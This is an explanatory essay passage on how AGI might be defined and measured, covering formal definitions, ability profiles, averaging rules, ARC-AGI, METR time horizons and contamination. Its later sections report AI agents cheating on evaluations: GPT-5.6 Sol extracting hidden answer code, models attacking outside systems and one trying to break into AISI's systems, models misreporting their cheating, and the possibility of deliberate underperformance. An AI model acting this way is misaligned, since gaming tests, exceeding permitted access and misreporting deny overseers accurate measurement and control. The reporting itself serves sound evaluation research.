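In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to turn the formula into a usable test for people, animals and machines. They replaced *K* with a complexity measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 10 + 10 = 20. An examiner can calculate this measure because checking whether any program scores below 20 only requires running a limited number of short programs for a limited time.

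The test also excludes environments from which an examiner would learn nothing about the agent. The agent's actions must keep affecting its rewards, and an agent that acts at random must score zero on average. The test starts with simple environments, then gives harder ones after success and easier ones after failure. The examiner can stop it at any time, but a longer session gives a more reliable result.

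A simplified version compared people with Q-learning, a textbook method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The test worlds had only a few cells, and the researchers found no clear difference between the people and the program. The people could also do things the program couldn't, such as read a lease or cook dinner, so the test evidently missed most of the difference between them. Larger worlds might have helped, but someone would still have had to choose which ones to use.

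### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can get a system to nearly any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. Deep Blue's skill at chess came largely from its programmers, so its victory was evidence of their intelligence. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

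His formula, without its weights for the value of each task and for different courses of training, averages the following quantity over a chosen range of tasks:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

A task counts only if the system reaches a set level of skill at it. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final task differs greatly from the practice. Prior knowledge is the useful information the system had at the start, and experience is what it received during practice.

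Suppose two systems learn to run a returns desk equally well. The difficulty is 60 for both, and each began with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If the first needed 20 units of experience, Chollet's formula gives it a score of 60/(10 + 20) = 2. If the second needed 590 units, it scores 60/(10 + 590) = 0.1. The formula therefore rates the first as 20 times as intelligent, although both would get the same score on a benchmark of returns work.

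Learning efficiency is closer to what a government wants to know about a proto-AGI project, because a system that learns quickly can take on jobs that nobody has tested yet. However, Chollet's exact quantities depend on the same uncomputable notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's. They would be hard even to estimate for a large language model, because its developer may not disclose the training data. The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet based on the definition, avoid this problem by using puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. The definition also applies only to a stated range of tasks. Chollet chose the kinds of tasks people can learn, and considered human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

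### From levels to profiles

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a simpler scheme called Levels of AGI. It sorts systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. The performance levels are No AI (level 0), Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Under this scheme, SHRDLU was an emerging narrow AI, a grammar checker was an expert narrow AI, Deep Blue was a virtuoso narrow AI and ChatGPT was an "emerging AGI".

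The grid lets officials describe a system more precisely than a single yes or no, but it does not give them a measurement. Scientific American points out that the DeepMind paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must manage to count as general, or how to establish the levels of human performance. Under the grid, the telephone company's versatile chatbot could still be classed as either a competent narrow AI or an emerging AGI.

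*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of studying which test scores rise and fall together.

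| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
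| Storing long-term memories | Recall a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses of a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their totals do not describe current systems. The profile still shows what a total can hide. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90 points and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

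This is a measurement in the sense that someone can perform it and get a number, but the number depends on many decisions that could have been made differently. For example, planning and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are each worth 1 point out of 100. People also grade the tasks by hand and may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and describe their equal weights as one of many possible choices.

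They also had to decide what counts as the system's own ability. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long text each time or letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", which can create an illusion of generality. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would instead examine the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and customers use them together. They acknowledge that this makes the same model more or less intelligent depending on its harness, the software that supplies its tools and carries out its actions. A chatbot with a good electronic notebook might therefore get credit for memory under Burnell and Yamamori's framework but not under Hendrycks's.

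Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also start from the psychology of human thought and use ten abilities, but their list is noticeably different. It consists of perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They do not count mathematics as a separate ability. Speed makes up a tenth of the total for Hendrycks and colleagues, but Burnell and colleagues treat it separately from the ten abilities because it depends partly on the hardware.

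But their procedure is stricter. An examiner gives the system many kinds of task that its developer has never seen, and outsiders check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. For each ability, the examiner reports the percentage of those people the system beat and the uncertainty in that figure. The examiner does not have to combine the results into one score.

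The framework is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues publish profiles only of imaginary systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. One of the imaginary systems beats the median person on all ten abilities, which few people could do, so a law that defined AGI this way would require more of a machine than most adults can achieve. If the abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in eleven.

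### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

A government that wants a yes or no must reduce a profile of ability scores to a single verdict, and that verdict can depend on how the scores are averaged. A system that scored 90 out of 100 on eight abilities and 0 on the other two would have an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 72. Its geometric mean would be 0, because that method multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The first average would put the system most of the way to AGI, while the second would show no progress at all.

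The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is too forgiving because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory. A family of averages, the generalised means, makes the amount of forgiveness adjustable:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

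Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to get the coherence-based measure, which is high only if a system does well at both lenient and strict values of *p*.

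Fourati applied this to the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using a version in which GPT-5's total was 58. The table compares the results with those of two imaginary systems, the uneven one and one that scores 60 on everything.

| Rule | Eight 90s and two 0s | Ten 60s | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 72 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 58 | 60 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 60 | 0 | 16 |
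| Coherence-based measure | about 25 | 60 | 7 | 24 |

The uneven system scores higher than the even one on the ordinary average but lower in all the other rows. GPT-5 drops from being more than halfway to AGI to being less than a quarter of the way there.

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 on memory storage. It is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean 0. A number a million times smaller would lower the score to about 4. The coherence-based measure is less sensitive to this replacement, and GPT-5 would still score about 22 with true zeros. But it is very sensitive to the range of *p*. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would put GPT-5 in the mid-forties.

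Fourati defends the lower figures partly by comparing them with results on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5, for example, scored 10 to 18 percent on one of the ARC-AGI tests, which is closer to the model's lower figure of 24 than to its 58. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved isn't the same quantity as an average over human abilities, and scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the 58. The practical argument about bottlenecks is better, since an employee who forgets everything overnight can't run a project, however good they are at mathematics.

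That argument suits a funder who wants to know how far a system is from replacing a whole employee, but it suits a regulator much less. If a law applied only to systems with a high geometric mean, a company could escape it by leaving out one ability, for example by selling a highly capable model that stores no memories. That model might still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI does. A developer looking for investors would prefer the ordinary average.

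### Is there anything to measure?

These disagreements may mean only that the instruments are poor, but some critics conclude that general intelligence is not a property at all. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing, "artificial or natural". Different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children's minds change readily, which makes them fast learners but bad at long-term planning.

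People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence, or *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 of the models, all tested on the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Some of this reflects later models being better at nearly everything, but the figure was still 77 percent after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

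The factor may be weakening. It explained 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from the year to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for long reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the later group, with only four models, is too small to establish a change.

Even a very strong factor would not help an official judge a particular project. It describes how scores vary across a group, so nobody can calculate it for one new system. It also does not show that the systems in the group have broad abilities. If twenty pocket calculators differ only in how worn their keys are, the ones that do best at addition will also do best at multiplication, and one factor will explain almost all the variation in their scores, even though none of them can write a letter.

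*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) tries to settle the question by proof. It treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution giving the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. To count as AGI, an agent must do well on most tasks drawn from the distribution, learn from experience, combine its skills and meet several other conditions.

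The central proof applies to any agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent passes if the examiner draws only the first task and fails if the examiner draws only the second. So the statement "this agent is an AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the distribution of tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula includes every computable environment, but the reference machine determines the weight of each one, so choosing the machine amounts to choosing a distribution.

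Majumdar also argues that a system's status as an AGI is fragile, because adding a few tasks it cannot do will make it fail the definition. According to the paper, an arbitrarily small change is enough, but the proof does not support that. If the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks, the proof works only when the added tasks make up more than 5 percent of the new mixture.

Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, to show that no program can read the code of every possible agent and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. This doesn't prevent an examiner from running one agent on a finite list of tasks, with a fixed time limit, and counting its successes. Software companies test their products even though the same theorem implies that no program can always decide whether another program will ever print the word "hello".

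*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, proposes dropping the term AGI. It argues that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, seems superb at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can now beat him easily. On this view, calling an AI "general" because it matches people mistakes one narrow range of tasks for all of them.

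Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything a computer could, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Each side is right about its own sense of the word. But a ministry mostly needs to know about tasks that people care about, and human breadth is a good standard for that, even if it covers only a small part of the mathematically possible problems.

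Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the idea of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outdo people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. Like Chollet's definition, which they acknowledge as the closest to their own, this measure would detect a promising learner that a test of existing skills would miss. But they leave "useful" undefined, and an examiner measuring the speed of learning still has to choose what the system should learn.

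Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has a more political objection. He calls AGI an unscientific construct and thinks it distracts governments from the actual uses of AI. He thinks the idea wrongly assumes that a machine's intelligence can be general without limit, that machines will have desires of their own, and that superior calculation brings power over the physical world. The last two assumptions matter for arguments about catastrophe, but a government can test a system's breadth, for example by checking whether it could do thirty different office jobs, without making either of them.

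### Measuring by convention

The strongest of these arguments show that a measure of generality depends on human choices, but they don't show that it is useless. Any inflation rate also depends on choices. Statisticians decide which goods go into the basket and how much weight to give to rent, and a different basket would give a different rate. Rising prices are still real, and governments use the rate to adjust pensions every year.

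*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, applies this reasoning to the psychological tests. The theory of human abilities behind the tests has independent support, because psychologists developed it long before anyone wanted a verdict on AI. The later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, what weights to use and what counts as a pass lack that support, so whoever makes them should disclose them. Using the published scores, the framework finds that the 2025 systems fail the strong claim to match a well-educated adult, which requires parity across the whole profile. That verdict is clear and anyone can check it, but it rests on a convention.

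Once someone has stated the range of tasks, an examiner can use ordinary statistics to estimate how often a system would fail within it. If the system succeeds at all of 300 tasks drawn at random from the range, the examiner can be 95 percent confident that it would fail fewer than 1 percent of all the tasks in the range. Majumdar's proofs do not contradict that conclusion, because it applies only to the stated range.

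A definition adopted by convention can still be a bad one. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can measure profit precisely, but as Hendrycks and colleagues observe, the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The definition lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what it is supposed to. The ten-ability score is much more valid in this sense, and the plan of Burnell and colleagues would probably be more valid still if someone carried it out.

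The Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation fitting all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible". A government needs only a single list of tasks, a passing level for each and a rule for combining the results, all chosen for its own purpose and fixed before any developer applies.

People could then dispute the choice of tasks, as they do the contents of a price index. Unlike prices, however, AI systems can be trained to score well. Developers would train them on anything that resembled the published list, and a high score might soon show only that they had prepared well for it.

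## Can tests on unfamiliar problems expose a prepared demonstration?

Developers cannot train a system on a problem that an examiner has only just written. A system that depends on prepared answers, or on practice with thousands of similar questions, should therefore do much worse when the problem is unfamiliar. For example, an engine prepared only for letters about parking would fail on a letter about a library fine. The examiner does not have to work out how someone might have rigged the demonstration, whereas sceptics of the Mechanical Turk had to guess where a chess player could hide in the cabinet.

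A few unfamiliar problems can be strong evidence. Suppose a prepared system has a 10 percent chance of solving each one by luck, and a capable system has an 80 percent chance. If each is given three problems, the prepared system will solve all three once in 1,000 attempts, and the capable one will do so about half the time. The capable system is therefore about 500 times as likely to get a perfect result.

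The calculation assumes that the problems are new to the system, which is hard to guarantee when developers train on much of the public internet. New problems also won't expose a hidden person, who would do better on the letter about the library fine than on the letters about parking. The Turk's hidden player coped well with chess positions that nobody had rehearsed, so an examiner still has to make sure that the machine is doing the work.

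### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019 to accompany his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs them. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, one pair might show a green outline around some black cells, which turn yellow. Another might show two green outlines, one with a gap, and only the cells inside the unbroken outline turn yellow. The solver then gets a new grid with several outlines and has to colour in the right cells. Anyone who understands the difference between inside and outside can do this, and general knowledge doesn't help.

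AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did even worse, rising from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize considered o3 genuinely able to adapt to new tasks. However, OpenAI never released the tested version to the public, and the o3 it released four months later was a different one.

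ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average person scored 53 percent or less. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 53 percent by the end of the year.

In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize describes one game in which the player adjusts the volumes of several objects until their levels match set heights. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that no leading model scored above 0.5 percent when the test launched in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent with a standard harness that September, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've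 entered the AGI era*.

| Version | What the solver does | Human performance | Earlier AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finds a rule from a few examples | About 30 seconds per puzzle | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Finds rules with several steps | About 5 minutes per puzzle; average score at most 53% | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | Above 53% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
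| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays games without instructions | At least 2 of 10 people finish each game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The foundation designs these tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. A low score at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks, and is a poor guide to how far AI is from human ability in general.

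### Secrecy, human players and scoring

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The foundation has published 25 as a demonstration and keeps 110 back. It uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developer's servers. It reserves the other half for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the published ones and rely on different mechanisms, so practice on the published games should not help much. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

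Ten members of the public tried each game at a centre in San Francisco. They received a fee, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. A game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten finished it. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, in the sense that somebody solved each one, but as many as eight of the ten people who tried a game may have failed to finish it.

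To score a level, the examiner divides *h*, the number of actions that a reasonably good human player needed, by *a*, the number that the AI needed, and squares the result:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 percent. If the AI is more efficient than the human, a cap limits the extra credit. Later levels carry more weight, from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth. Suppose the human figure is 10 actions on every level, and an AI finishes three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

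(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / 15 ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent, although it finished three levels out of five.

The squaring penalises systems that win by trying everything, but it also gives a slow learner almost the same score as a system that learns nothing. A commenter, momom2, objects to this and to the human figure, which is close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others. The score also depends on which player sets *h*. At launch, The Decoder reported that *h* came from the second-best of the ten players. By April the foundation was using roughly the middle player among those who finished the level, an easier standard.

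### METR's time horizon

A government may care more about useful work than about puzzles. METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring an AI's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the AI completes with a 50 percent success rate.

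METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, *P*, on a task that takes a human the time *t*:

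*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*)^*b*)

*H* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is one half. With an *H* of 2 hours and a *b* of 1, an agent would have an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon would therefore be half an hour.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

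When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and an examiner who sees few failures cannot tell the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent. METR warned in May that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

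Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November to include much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

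### The sample of tasks

Most criticism of METR concerns its choice of tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score all the tasks, that none requires dealing with other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. He also thinks the human testers were too few and too similar to METR's own staff. METR had itself disclosed the tasks' unrealistic features. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that it was important to define the range of tasks it wanted to measure.

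Another objection is that developers train for this kind of work. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time, many of them security puzzles and machine-learning problems that developers were already targeting. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen the horizon considerably.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts the horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at a few hours, whereas METR's figure is about a week. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers resemble new hires who have never seen the project, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, an insider would finish a tester's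 week of work in half a day, and the two figures would nearly agree.

Benchmark projections and results on real tasks agree less well at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while projections from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. Some of the real tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible, and Naam's OpenAI figure includes a correction for this. His estimates are a good reason not to treat the benchmark horizon as a forecast of what an AI can do unsupervised in an office. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so agents were improving on real tasks too.

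The larger worry is construct validity, meaning whether the test measures the right thing. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But their test design has improved from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to borderline.

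The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI ability. Such an index may still rank models in the right order, but an official can't use it to determine which jobs the top model could take over.

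### Why a score may be too high

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the data a system learned from. Keeping the items secret prevents the simplest form, but a developer can still train the system on imitations. A model can generate thousands of new puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, solve them, check the answers automatically and learn from the successful attempts. Once a system has trained on millions of these, few hidden puzzles are really unfamiliar to it.

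The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. Its best evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI gives those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. This shows that the puzzles were no longer a test of adapting to something new, though not how much the material raised the model's score.

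A developer can also get an inflated score by running a test many times and publishing the best result, even if it doesn't cheat on any of them. A model with an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks will average 50, but its best score in 20 runs will be about 59. Before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In September 2026, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected OpenAI of repeated testing after it changed several published figures for GPT-6 Astra, Live Science reports. The changes are only circumstantial evidence, since a company may also revise a figure to correct a mistake.

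The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that its provider had adapted than with the standard one. A harness may contain general-purpose tools, such as a good notebook, or strategies that a person devised for this particular test. If it contains such strategies, part of the score is due to that person's work. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100 percent on all the published ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves.

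### Cheating during the test

AI agents that can use a computer may also find the answers during the test, even if the problem is unfamiliar. Examiners call it cheating when an agent improves its score in a way that the rules forbid or the task's designer did not intend, whatever the reason for the behaviour. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent gets information it was not supposed to have.

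In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden checks. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

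Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found attempted cheating in every model it checked. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists common methods, including searching the internet for solutions and attacking computers outside the test. Once, when AISI accidentally set an impossible task, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems, which set off a security alarm. Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to cheating attempts and described their attempts as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that much depends on how a developer trains them.

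In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, published how often many models cheated across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. At those rates, Astra would cheat on about 4 tasks in a 500-task benchmark and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 314, so a comparison of their uncorrected scores would mean very little. Rates will differ on other tests because some are easier to cheat on.

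TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check instead of for doing the task. Better training should therefore reduce cheating, and the lowest rates suggest that it can. Sol's cheating was fairly obvious, which gave METR some confidence that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. But METR cautions that if a later model seems to misbehave much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection.

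### Why a score may be too low

An examiner can also miss a system's abilities. In the official ARC-AGI-3 test, a model gets no tools, only a prompt with instructions that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to give its next move. Each screen contains 4,096 cells, so a record of past moves soon reaches the limit of how much text a model can take in at once. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its own history by running short programs. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without the harness and 97.1 percent with it. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent both with and without the harness.

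The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and it excludes them from its official results. But in its own example, the benefit did carry over at least once. The Duke researchers had worked on three other games and had no access to the one where the harness made such a difference. An official who saw only the 0.0 percent score would have concluded that the model could not play the game at all, when it mainly lacked a way to consult its notes.

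More ordinary mistakes have the same effect. An agent may reach its text limit before it finishes, or fail because the test software is broken. METR therefore tries each new model on a small practice set, chooses a suitable harness and fixes obvious faults before running the main test. A model could also underperform deliberately, though METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

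### The experimenter's regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicted but nobody had observed. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing, but Weber doubted that their detectors were good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the scientists, saw that the argument was circular. Physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and they needed a working detector to know that. Collins called this the experimenter's regress.

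If a system scores 99 percent on a test for AGI and still cannot do an office job, people can blame either the test or the system. There is no agreed example of AGI, so nobody can settle the matter by giving the test to one. By contrast, a student whose thermometer reads 40 degrees in boiling water blames the thermometer, because everyone already knows the boiling point of water.

METR faced a similar problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different readings. It concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI supplied and partly from the long-term trend in AI, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. This was sensible, but an examiner who discounts readings that depart from the trend will also tend to discount a real breakthrough.

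The ARC-AGI series shows the regress too. When models reached human scores on a version, the foundation credited them with some real reasoning but decided that training on similar puzzles had weakened the test, so it released a harder one. It had good evidence from Gemini for that decision. Still, someone who thought AGI had already arrived could accuse the foundation of unfairly raising the standard, and neither side could use an ARC-AGI score to prove itself right.

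### Calibrating the test

Scientists usually escape the regress by calibration, which means trying an instrument on something they already understand. Weber's critics fed small pulses of energy into the bars and found that their data analysis detected the pulses better than his. Weber objected that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins thought this exposed a weakness in calibration, because it works only if the test signal resembles the unknown one. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration and the other evidence together had given physicists good reason to reject Weber's claim. Most physicists agreed, and they also used artificial signals to test the detectors that first found gravitational waves in 2015.

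A test for AGI can be checked on people, who have the breadth in question, and on programs known to be narrow. People should score high and the narrow programs low. The ARC Prize Foundation uses both human testers and programs that press buttons at random. It aims to reject any level beyond the introductory ones if a random player would solve it more than once in 10,000 attempts.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing from training. It maps the screens it has visited and keeps trying actions it has not tried yet. In an early trial of ARC-AGI-3, the program solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, came third on the hidden games, and did much better than agents built on leading language models. But it could not write software or summarise a contract, as those models could. An official who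 used that trial to rank systems by generality would have placed the program above the more general models.

Calibrating a test on people can also mislead examiners about AI systems. Someone who quickly learns an unfamiliar game can usually learn a filing system too, so examiners can learn a lot about a person from a short test. Deep Blue, which played chess at a champion's level but could do nothing else, showed that this need not be true of machines. Examiners therefore have to check directly whether AI systems that do well at games also do well at other work.

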